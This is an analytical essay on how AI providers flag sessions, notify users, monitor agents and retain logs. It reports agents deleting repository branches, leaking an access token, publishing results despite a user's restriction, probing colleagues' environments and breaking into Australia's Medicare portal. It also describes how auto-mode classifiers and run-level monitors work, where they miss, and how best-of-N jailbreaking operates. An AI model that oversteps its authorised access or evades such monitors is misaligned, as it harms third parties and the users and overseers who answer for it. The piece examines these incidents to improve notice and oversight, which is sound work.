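Suppose the engineer thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that a classifier flagged her session. Let $a$ be the chance that the assistant answers "yes" if the session was flagged, and $b$ the chance that it answers "yes" if it wasn't. After a "yes", the probability of a flag is

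$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{yes}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

If the assistant has no access to the flag, then $a$ equals $b$ for any given conversation, and the formula reduces to $\pi$. She therefore learns nothing about the flag from a confession or a denial. The assistant may well say "yes" more often to people who asked for exploit code, but that doesn't help her, because she already knows what she asked for.

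The model does sometimes receive a trace of the flag. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions to the system prompt after a detection. The model can read them, but they may not explain why they were added. GPT-6 Astra presumably also receives some signal to apply its broader refusals for higher-risk accounts. OpenAI also uses a safeguard called "safety context", which combines safety signals from several conversations. But a model can react to a signal without being able to describe it accurately, and its provider may have instructed it to keep the signal confidential.

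A fallback makes the assistant's account even less reliable. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, Anthropic passes the text written so far to a second model, which continues from it. If the engineer then asks why the style changed halfway through, the second model has to explain words it didn't write, and it may invent a reason.

Asking which model is active has a similar weakness if the provider chooses the model separately for each message, as OpenAI did when it rerouted sensitive conversations in 2025. A person might get a reply about grief from one model, ask "Which model are you?", and get a truthful answer from another. The provider's records can show which model wrote the earlier reply, but the person wouldn't have needed to ask if a label beside that reply had named the model.

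### What the constitution and the Model Spec require

Both companies publish rules for what their models should tell users. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says Claude should basically never lie, including white lies, and should express no more and no less confidence than it has. Claude should tell users what it can't help with regardless of an operator's instructions, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It may decline all or part of a task, but it should not present a deliberately weakened result as its best work.

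The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have a similar rule. The assistant should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. It may keep its reasons for refusing private, partly to avoid encouraging people to attack the refusal, as long as it is open about refusing. By default, it should not mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding.

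These rules fit the earlier analysis of notices because they require disclosure of the outcome but allow secrecy about the details. However, they govern only what the model writes. Claude may be committed to telling the engineer what it can't help with, but if a classifier blocks her request in an operator's product before Claude writes anything, the provider and the operator have to tell her through the notice. The provider can also break this commitment without the model's involvement. Anthropic's withdrawn limits on Fable 5 would have done so by weakening answers from outside the conversation.

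### "Was I flagged?"

Suppose the engineer gets her exploit code, finds it shorter than she expected, sees no notice, and asks the assistant, "Was I flagged?" The assistant has received no information about any flag.

If a user asks whether her conversation has been flagged, the assistant might reply, "No, nothing in this conversation has been flagged." This could be true, but the assistant has no basis for saying it. If a background classifier has already flagged the session, or does so an hour later, the provider's own product has misinformed her. She may then paste in a client's name that she would have left out had she known staff might read the log.

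The assistant might instead reply, "Probably, because you asked for exploit code, so a safety filter may have weakened my answer." This is a guess from the same facts she already has, though it sounds more candid. She may throw away good code, or post a screenshot as proof that the company sabotages its customers. People treated Claude's confessions in much the same way during the accusations of November 2026.

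An accurate reply would be: "I can't see whether a safety classifier flagged this conversation. Those checks run separately and can happen after I answer. If the app had switched models, it should have labelled the answer. I can go through the code with you and check whether anything is missing." This reply doesn't help an attacker, because the provider has already published everything in it. Checking the code also addresses her practical worry, and she can do that without knowing whether the conversation was flagged. The sentence about labels is accurate only in a product that shows them, so an operator's assistant may have to leave it out.

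The assistant should not add that it held nothing back unless it has grounds to. If the system prompt contains a confidential instruction to limit exploit code, the assistant can honestly reply that it has instructions on security topics, that they affected this answer, and that it can't share them. This gives an attacker some information, but the constitution and the Model Spec both rule out pretending that the answer was complete.

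The conflict is sharpest when a provider is investigating a user and the model's input includes the flag. If the user asks about it, confirming the flag would alert them, and denying it would be a lie. The simplest solution is to keep investigative flags out of everything the model reads, so that "I can't see whether you were flagged" remains true for everyone. If the model needs a risk signal to do its job, as Astra apparently does, the provider should have it tell every user that it can't discuss whether an account has been flagged, because declining only when there is a flag would reveal it.

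The assistant would be more useful if the provider let it look up the notices already sent to the user. It could then tell the engineer that an automated check had delayed two of her requests on Tuesday, or that the provider had sent her no notices. In the second case, it should add that the provider doesn't announce every flag, because otherwise she would reasonably conclude that she hadn't been flagged.

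## When the flagged conduct is the agent's own

Suppose the security engineer asks an agent to clear old test logs from her project, and the agent also deletes a partner company's results from a shared folder. If a classifier flags the deletion, the flagged conduct is the agent's, and the engineer is probably the person who most needs to know. She may have lost work of her own. Her employer will want an explanation from her, because the agent used her login. She may also be able to restore the files, but only if she finds out while a backup still exists.

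### Why notice costs less here

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and none of them is a reason to suspect the user. The agent may be overeager to help and do more than the user would approve. It may make a mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may follow instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

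Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a remote repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Telling the engineer about the upload lets her cancel the token and doesn't put an investigation at risk.

Tipping off matters only if the user ordered the harm, like an employee who has an agent wipe the company's server. Let $u$ be the share of correct agent flags where this is so, $c$ the cost of tipping off one such user, and $r$ the value of notice to a user whose agent did something she hadn't asked for. Leaving false flags aside, notice is better than silence if

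$$(1-u)\,r > u\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c}{r} < \frac{1-u}{u}$$

If 5% of these users ordered the harm, notice is better unless the harm from tipping off one of them is more than 19 times the benefit of notifying a user who has damage to repair. A more precise classifier weakened the case for immediate notice with misuse flags because more of the recipients were offenders, but it strengthens the case with agent flags because more of the recipients have something to fix.

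False flags still cost users attention, and that limits how many notices a provider can usefully send.

### What auto mode checks before an action runs

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Its classifier now makes many decisions that developers used to make by clicking "approve".

Claude Code first applies the user's rules about which commands to allow or forbid. It then lets through most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually review and undo. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and internet requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier's default rules block the agent from sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deleting data in bulk from cloud storage, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

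The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier then decides whether the user authorised the particular action. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job could have belonged to someone else.

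The check has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results:

| What Anthropic measured | Sample size | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tool calls by its own staff that the classifier blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
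| Real overeager actions that it missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that it missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure matters most to users but is also the least certain. It comes from about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current rates may differ.

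The miss rate may be much higher on harder cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This is a second-hand account of a test built to find the classifier's limits, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

People do worse than the classifier, at least when they are clicking through prompts. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands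 early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A provider that alerts users to every doubtful action is likely to see the same decline.

### What the user sees after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. In most sessions the reason is only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The user gets a notification, and Claude Code adds the action to a "Recently blocked" list, where she can approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking her for approval.

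This notice is better than most of those in the previous section because it identifies the exact action and gives the user a way to correct a mistake. It also limits how much a mistake disrupts the task. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Stopping the whole task each time would make long jobs impractical.

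However, if the classifier's response is unreadable, or a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action without a notification or an entry in the list. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask, so the agent carries on without running the action. Anthropic also warns that if a user says "don't push" early in a long session, the classifier can lose that instruction when Claude Code condenses the conversation. A permanent rule in the settings avoids this problem. For unattended runs, the agent's final summary should list everything the classifier blocked, because the user may otherwise assume that the agent finished the job.

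A list of blocked actions leaves out any the classifier missed. Those actions run, and the user may not learn of them until a later review or until she finds the damage. In one such review, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

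The users had chosen their own settings, so differences in their work might explain part of that gap. Either way, Anthropic's grading identified sessions in which its agent had apparently done serious damage, and Anthropic does not report whether it told those users. Some had surely noticed already, but others may not have, and a model's grade would have been enough reason to ask them to check.

### Watching a whole sequence of actions

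Auto mode judges actions as they come up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why this may not be enough for agents that work for hours or days. Each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would have refused.

During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI told the model in one test to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model found general instructions to submit results to a contest's public GitHub page and followed them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but prompt notice could not have made the results private again, because other people had already seen them and six later record-setting entries in the contest cited the submission.

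OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run so far for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can look more closely and let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. These users were OpenAI's own staff, but the "Review findings" screen described earlier gives ChatGPT users a similar choice.

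To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gives no numbers. It rated all the misses as low severity. In one of them, the model tried without good reason to get into other OpenAI employees' computing environments, and failed. Those employees could reasonably want to know about the attempt, even though "low severity" may be a fair description.

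Letting the user decide whether to continue makes sense when her own files are at stake. It works less well when the agent is damaging someone else's property, because a user with a deadline may click "continue" when the risk isn't hers. In a business product, the operator could require a second person to approve the restart if the monitor's findings involve systems outside the organisation.

### The Medicare portal

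The clearest example of the consequences of delay involves an agent with no outside user. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are Australian, so the breach falls on 19 June rather than the 18 June given in other reports.

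| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
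| 19 September | The minister's team informs the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began doing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

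But other people could still find the flaw. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach, and the agency didn't hear from OpenAI for the first 29. If OpenAI had written within 48 hours of 12 August and the agency had taken the same five days to respond, the portal would have gone offline about 27 days sooner.

Some of the delay was on the Australian side. The email sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours, and another week passed before the minister's team told the Prime Minister's office. But OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI had already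 apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes Kwon's conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI now plans to notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and Kwon said that OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is a sensible change, because to take the portal offline, Services Australia needed to know only which system the agent had entered, roughly how, and whom to call.

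Telling the public is a separate decision. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. An announcement while the flaw was open could have attracted attackers, so it made sense to tell the affected organisation first. But that risk was a weak reason to keep the incident from the public once the portal was offline.

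### Which laws require a report

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk. Fortune (2026) reports that they must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents within 15 days, and about the most severe within two. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

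Fortune also wrote that no U.S. legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. A provider would still need to check state laws.

The Australian government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the reporting rules and examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources initially thought it unlikely that OpenAI had done so, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after an OpenAI agent hacked a government portal"), which relays reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

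The European duty that Fortune describes is to tell a regulator, so a provider could meet it without telling the person whose files its agent deleted. Data-breach laws may require notice to people whose personal information an agent exposed, but a deleted folder of test results might contain none. Even where a law applies, 15 days is far too long for someone whose backups are kept for only a week. A provider should therefore promise in its own terms of service to notify the people affected, and set a much shorter deadline.

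### A deletion flagged an hour later

Suppose the engineer uses an operator's coding product, the check before the action misses the deletion, and a slower review flags it an hour later. An agent that takes one action a minute has taken 60 more by then, and some of them may depend on the deleted files.

The provider should pause the agent if it is still running and tell the engineer immediately, without waiting for staff to read the log. A false alarm is only a minor inconvenience to her because she can look in the folder to see whether the files are gone, and she knows whether she asked for that. Immediate notice of a misuse flag, by contrast, would alarm many innocent people who had no way to check it. To keep the engineer from ignoring these alerts, the provider should reserve them for completed actions that are hard to reverse and put minor ones in a list.

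The user needs to know where each deleted file was, when it was deleted, which command deleted it and what the agent did next. If the agent was following instructions in a document or web page, she needs to know which one, so she doesn't run the task again with the same material. She also needs a copy of the relevant log to show her employer that she didn't order the deletion. The provider shouldn't count the flag against her account until someone has established who caused the deletion.

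The operator should get the same facts at the same time, along with the request number. The operator may be able to restore files that she can't, and it can stop other customers' agents running with the same instructions. It doesn't need the rest of her conversation.

The partner company needs to know which files are gone, when the agent deleted them, whether it copied them anywhere first, and whom to contact. The provider probably can't tell from a folder name who owns the files, so the engineer or the operator will have to notify the partner. A deadline of 24 hours after someone confirms the deletion would leave time to try restoring the files from a backup first. The operator should check that the message went out, because the engineer may be tempted to keep quiet. If the agent had broken into the partner's own server, as in the Medicare case, the provider should contact the partner directly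 and at once, because the way in might still be open.

| Who | How soon | What the provider or operator can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | Immediately | The classifier's score and rules, the operator's confidential instructions, and the contents of files she has no right to see |
| The operator | Immediately | The classifier's score and rules, and unrelated parts of her session |
| The partner company | Within 24 hours of confirmation | Her prompts, the rest of the log, and her name if her employer can answer for her |

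The provider can withhold the classifier's score, since the engineer doesn't need it to restore a file. It can also keep the model's internal reasoning confidential if it gives an accurate account of what the agent did. But it shouldn't withhold the commands that the agent ran with her login.

The review might instead suggest that she ordered the deletion herself, perhaps to destroy evidence before leaving the company. Telling her the files are gone would then give her no new information. The operator and the partner should still hear about the deletion on the same schedule, and the provider can delay telling her that its staff are investigating.

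## Keeping, reading and deleting flagged logs

When the security engineer deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen at once. The provider's copy lasts longer, and a flag can keep it in storage for years. During that time, the provider's staff may read it or train a classifier on it, and a court may demand it. She can't see any of this, so she depends on the provider's rules and on some way of checking that the provider follows them.

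### What goes into the log

OpenAI tells developers that its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. If a person reviews the session, the provider will probably also have the reviewer's note.

A score takes up almost no space and contains none of the engineer's words, so a provider can justify keeping it. But a high score for biological weapons next to someone's name is still an accusation, and only the session's text can show whether it is right. If a reviewer reads the session and finds honest work, the provider should keep the reviewer's note for at least as long as the score. Otherwise, a second reviewer could find the score years later without the decision that cleared the engineer.

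An agent's log can also include the files, emails and web pages that the agent opened, many of which belong to other people. When the engineer's agent deleted the partner company's results, the commands and the instructions that led to them were enough to show what happened. The provider could keep those and delete the contents of unrelated files much sooner.

The log is often only one of several copies of a session's data. OpenAI stores "application state", the data that a product needs to continue a task, separately from its abuse monitoring logs. Some application state stays until the operator deletes it. If an agent sends data to an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep it, and the provider can't delete that copy.

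### One deleted chat with Claude

Suppose the engineer uses a personal Claude account on 1 December 2026 and deletes the chat the next day. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the storage periods but not the start date of the longer ones, so the dates below assume they start on the day of the chat.

| Date | If the chat was not flagged | If the chat was flagged | What she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
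| 1 December 2026 | Anthropic stores the chat | Anthropic stores the chat and the score | The chat, with a notice if the flag caused a fallback |
| 2 December 2026 | Anthropic removes it from her history | The same | The chat disappears |
| 1 January 2027 | Anthropic has deleted it from back-end storage by now | Anthropic may still have the text and the score | No change |
| 1 December 2028 | Nothing left to delete | Last day for the text | No change |
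| 1 December 2033 | Nothing left to delete | Last day for the score | No change |

These are maximum periods, but Anthropic may keep chats longer if the law requires it, to resolve a dispute or to combat violations. The seven-year period for scores now applies to flagged chats. An older statement, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, applied it to scores in all products, whether or not the chat had been flagged. The newer page gives no period for the scores of unflagged chats.

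From 2 December, the engineer's screen looks the same in both cases. She may reasonably think the chat is gone, and she no longer has a copy. If Anthropic restricted her account because of the chat a year later, only Anthropic could reread it, unless she had a right to obtain a copy. A sentence in the delete dialog would help: "If our systems flagged this chat, we may keep a copy for up to two years." Everyone would see the same sentence, so it wouldn't alert a suspect.

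Anthropic could also keep the score for five years after deleting the text. During that time nobody, including Anthropic, could check whether the classifier had been right. The score might still be useful for statistics, but a provider shouldn't use it against a user after deleting the evidence for it.

Anthropic also keeps data associated with feedback, such as a click on the thumbs-down button, for five years. If a user reports a wrongful refusal this way, Anthropic may keep the conversation longer than if it had only been flagged. Anthropic should tell users this on the feedback form before they send it.

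### What shorter periods would save

Anthropic's page ties the longer periods to an automated flag and doesn't offer a shorter period for flags that a later check clears. This matters because most flags can be wrong. The number of flagged sessions in storage eventually settles at the number that arrive each day multiplied by the number of days the provider keeps them. In the earlier example, a million sessions produced 5,095 flags, of which 5,000 were false. If that is one day's traffic and the provider keeps every flagged session for two years, it will hold

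$$5{,}095 \times 730 \approx 3.7 \text{ million}$$

flagged sessions, nearly all of them harmless.

The second classifier in that example cleared 4,505 of the day's flags and confirmed 590. If the provider deleted the cleared sessions after 30 days, the total would fall to

$$4{,}505 \times 30 + 590 \times 730 \approx 566{,}000$$

That is a reduction of about 85%. If reviewers then identified the 500 false flags among the 590 and the provider deleted them after 90 days, about 246,000 sessions would remain.

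But the second classifier also clears about five harmful sessions a day by mistake, and the provider would lose these after a month. Some might later turn out to be part of a larger campaign. Thirty days would have been long enough for Anthropic's ten-day investigation of GTG-1002, but not for a campaign that investigators first noticed after several months. A provider may prefer to keep cleared sessions longer if they were flagged for biological weapons, but it has little reason to do so for spam.

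A provider should also decide which classifiers can extend how long a chat is stored. Anthropic's retention pages don't explain whether a fallback caused only by Fable 5's safety margin counts as a flag for the two-year rule. If it does, and a student asked "What is protein?" in June 2026, Anthropic may keep the chat until June 2028. A wide safety margin is a poor reason to store a harmless chat for two years, even if it can justify switching to another model.

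Anthropic has raised its storage limits for flagged business chats. Its older statement set a limit of 90 days for business prompts that might violate its policy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* now gives the same limits as for consumers, two years for text and seven years for scores.

### The covered-models policy

Some businesses had avoided these periods through zero data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models that are substantially more capable than earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. By November the list contained Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic required customers to accept storage of prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data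 stays with the cloud company.

In April, before it introduced the policy, Anthropic recorded that it had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. A system that discards each prompt after checking it would refuse most of them, but only a system that can compare the prompts can detect that they are part of one attack.

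This example supports keeping some record, but not necessarily a month of full text. An attacker can send 300 prompts in minutes, and the provider could detect near-copies from compact fingerprints of the prompts. Anthropic's other examples, state espionage and data extortion, are better reasons to keep the text, because the steps of such a campaign may share no wording that fingerprints could match.

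Attackers can also exploit any fixed retention period by spreading out their requests. If someone makes 120 requests evenly over a year, only about ten fall within any 30 days. A 90-day period would cover about 30 of them, but it would triple the amount of innocent text in storage. The help page explains why Anthropic needs to keep data, but not why 30 days is the right length.

### Who may read a stored session

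By default, no Anthropic employee can read conversations stored under this policy. A few approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after a flag. According to *AI Advisory*, from the security vendor JetStream Security, Anthropic also says its tools prevent reviewers from exporting or downloading the data. A reviewer could still photograph a screen, but copying thousands of sessions that way would be difficult.

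Anthropic records each access in a log that it describes as tamper-proof, because reviewers can't suppress or change entries. Its help page does not explain the mechanism. A common way to build such a log is to give each entry $e_i$ a code that depends on the code before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. If someone changes an old entry, its code and all the later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so an outsider needs to keep a recent one to compare against.

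An access log can show that a reviewer opened a session, but not that they had a good reason, and it only protects users if someone reads it. A provider should make reviewers enter the flag number and a reason before the text appears, and have someone outside the team check a sample of the entries. Anthropic offers eligible organisations access transparency logs and encryption keys that they manage themselves, but consumers have to rely on Anthropic's own checks.

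Under the policy, Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The *Covered Models* page describes the exception more narrowly, as data "subject to a safety investigation". The difference could affect many customers, since an automated flag may not lead to an investigation. The narrower rule is better because it requires someone to decide that the session is worth keeping.

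Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) describes a white paper in which Anthropic covered the cases where it keeps data beyond 30 days. In July, Anthropic's help page still referred readers to the white paper for the threats it had in mind, but by October Anthropic had removed the reference. Customers need details like these threats to judge how often Anthropic might keep data beyond 30 days.

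### Why business customers objected

Forrester objected mainly on contractual grounds. A company that had negotiated zero data retention lost it for any traffic it sent to the new models, and could keep it only by using older ones. Such a company may have made promises to its own clients based on that agreement. A law firm that pastes a client's letter into Fable 5 can't easily explain to the client that an AI company now stores the letter for a month and may read it after a flag.

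*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which Anthropic published in September, reports that businesses generally accepted the value of monitoring but objected to Anthropic holding and reading the data. Adding another firm that stores their data meant notifying all their customers and changing contracts. Many also worked under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not have the necessary clearance.

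According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. A careful reviewer and a perfect access log would not have solved this problem, since the questions lose value if a copy exists where the model's developer might see it.

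Forrester also noted that the 30 days match a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring is now close to government visibility. This argument is weak because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns voluntary access to models before release, not customers' conversations.

According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike its data retention requirement, and that it could lose business if its rivals didn't adopt a similar one. On 19 August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its customers could keep zero data retention. About two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its requirement after what Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement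 for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes as pushback from enterprises.

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was due to arrive in phases from the autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still run during these conversations, but Anthropic can miss any attack that is visible only across stored requests. It evidently considers that risk acceptable for customers it has selected, which weakens the case for having imposed the rule on all of them in June.

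### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Both companies now want automated systems to search for patterns in data that their staff can't read. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's key. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the text.

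With Anthropic's system, the customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them. Flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

In both designs, the provider's software still has to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between promising that employees can't see the data and promising that the company's systems can't, and neither company makes the second promise. Customers therefore have to trust that the software sends back only what the provider claims.

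OpenAI's design gives it little information for deciding whether to restrict a customer. A label such as "cyber, high severity" would fit both an attack and the engineer's demonstration on her own company's server. OpenAI should therefore ask the customer for an explanation before it acts on the label, unless the danger is urgent.

Anthropic's design works well if a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer company is the victim and wants to know, but it works badly if the company itself is the attacker. The GTG-1002 group pretended to work for a cybersecurity firm. If such a group ran a front company that qualified for the scheme, every flag would go to the suspects. Anthropic's announcement does not describe a separate signal to its own staff, so preventing this depends largely on how carefully it chooses eligible customers.

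Neither design gives the engineer more privacy from her employer. Her company's security team may know that she had permission to test the server, which makes it a better judge of the flag than a stranger at Anthropic. But her company also decides whether she keeps her job, so if the flagged session includes a question about her health, she might much prefer that the stranger read it. An employer that receives flags should tell its staff who reads them and limit those readers to the part of the session that triggered the classifier.

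### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms compare

OpenAI also puts conditions on its promise of zero data retention. It may exclude particular models from that promise for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It then stores their content under an arrangement called Private Retention, in encrypted logs that people may not read unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, OpenAI may keep and read content that its classifiers flag.

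OpenAI tells an organisation about the closer monitoring under Safety Retention before it starts, which is unusual. An offender there might hear of it and leave, but OpenAI seems to have decided that breaking a promise about storage without warning would be worse.

| Service | Normal storage | Storage after a flag | Reading by the provider's staff | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, score up to 7 | Possible after a flag | Flagged chats, even after an opt-out |
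| Claude covered models, standard business terms | At least 30 days | Longer, up to 2 years under the general policy | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Only with permission |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Possible | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or answers | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Those images only | Only if the customer opts in |
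| OpenAI API, Private Retention | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Encrypted logs at OpenAI | Only if the law requires it | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API, Safety Retention | Unchanged for unflagged content | OpenAI may keep flagged content | Yes, for flagged content | Only if the customer opts in |

OpenAI makes the exception for images because US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. It also lists a technical exception to its rule against storing prompts. It may hold encrypted intermediate results on its machines for up to 24 hours to answer repeated prompts faster.

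### Training on flagged conversations

Consumers who opt out of training may not expect a flag to override their choice. Anthropic tells users on its help page that if they turn off the model improvement setting, it will not use their previous or new chats for future training. It also says it won't train future models on a deleted chat. The page's section on policy violations covers only storage.

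The privacy policy adds an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, the version that took effect on 12 January 2026 allows Anthropic to keep these conversations and train models on them even if the user has opted out. A user who read only the help page would get this wrong. They also couldn't tell whether deleting a flagged chat takes it out of training, because the promise on that page is about deleted chats in general.

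Anthropic has a good reason to want these conversations. Real attacks contain tricks its staff may not have thought of, and false positives show where a classifier is going wrong. The virologist who keeps losing access to the stronger model would benefit if her sessions helped correct those errors.

The harm from this reuse depends on what the provider trains. A classifier that returns only a score is unlikely to reveal a client's name, while a language model might repeat text from its training data. An archived version of Anthropic's policy described this use as improving its ability to detect and enforce violations. The older statement on data controls mentioned models for its trust and safety team. That purpose is narrower than "model training", and a provider that means only that should say so in its current terms.

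The provider also shouldn't train on a flag that nobody has checked. If a microbiologist's harmless sessions are labeled "harmful" in the training data, the next classifier will probably flag her more often. Once a reviewer has identified a mistake, the provider may not need her words, because staff could generate artificial examples of the same mistake and delete the original logs.

People may also read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. A September 2026 report described contractors reading ChatGPT conversations to rate the quality of answers, which users had not expected. If a provider explains only its safety reviews, users may think nobody reads unflagged chats, so the provider should list every purpose for which staff or contractors may read them.

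### When a court overrides a deletion promise

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting logs on schedule. In 2025, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had already erased from their histories. Those users had no part in the dispute and could do nothing about the order once it was made. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

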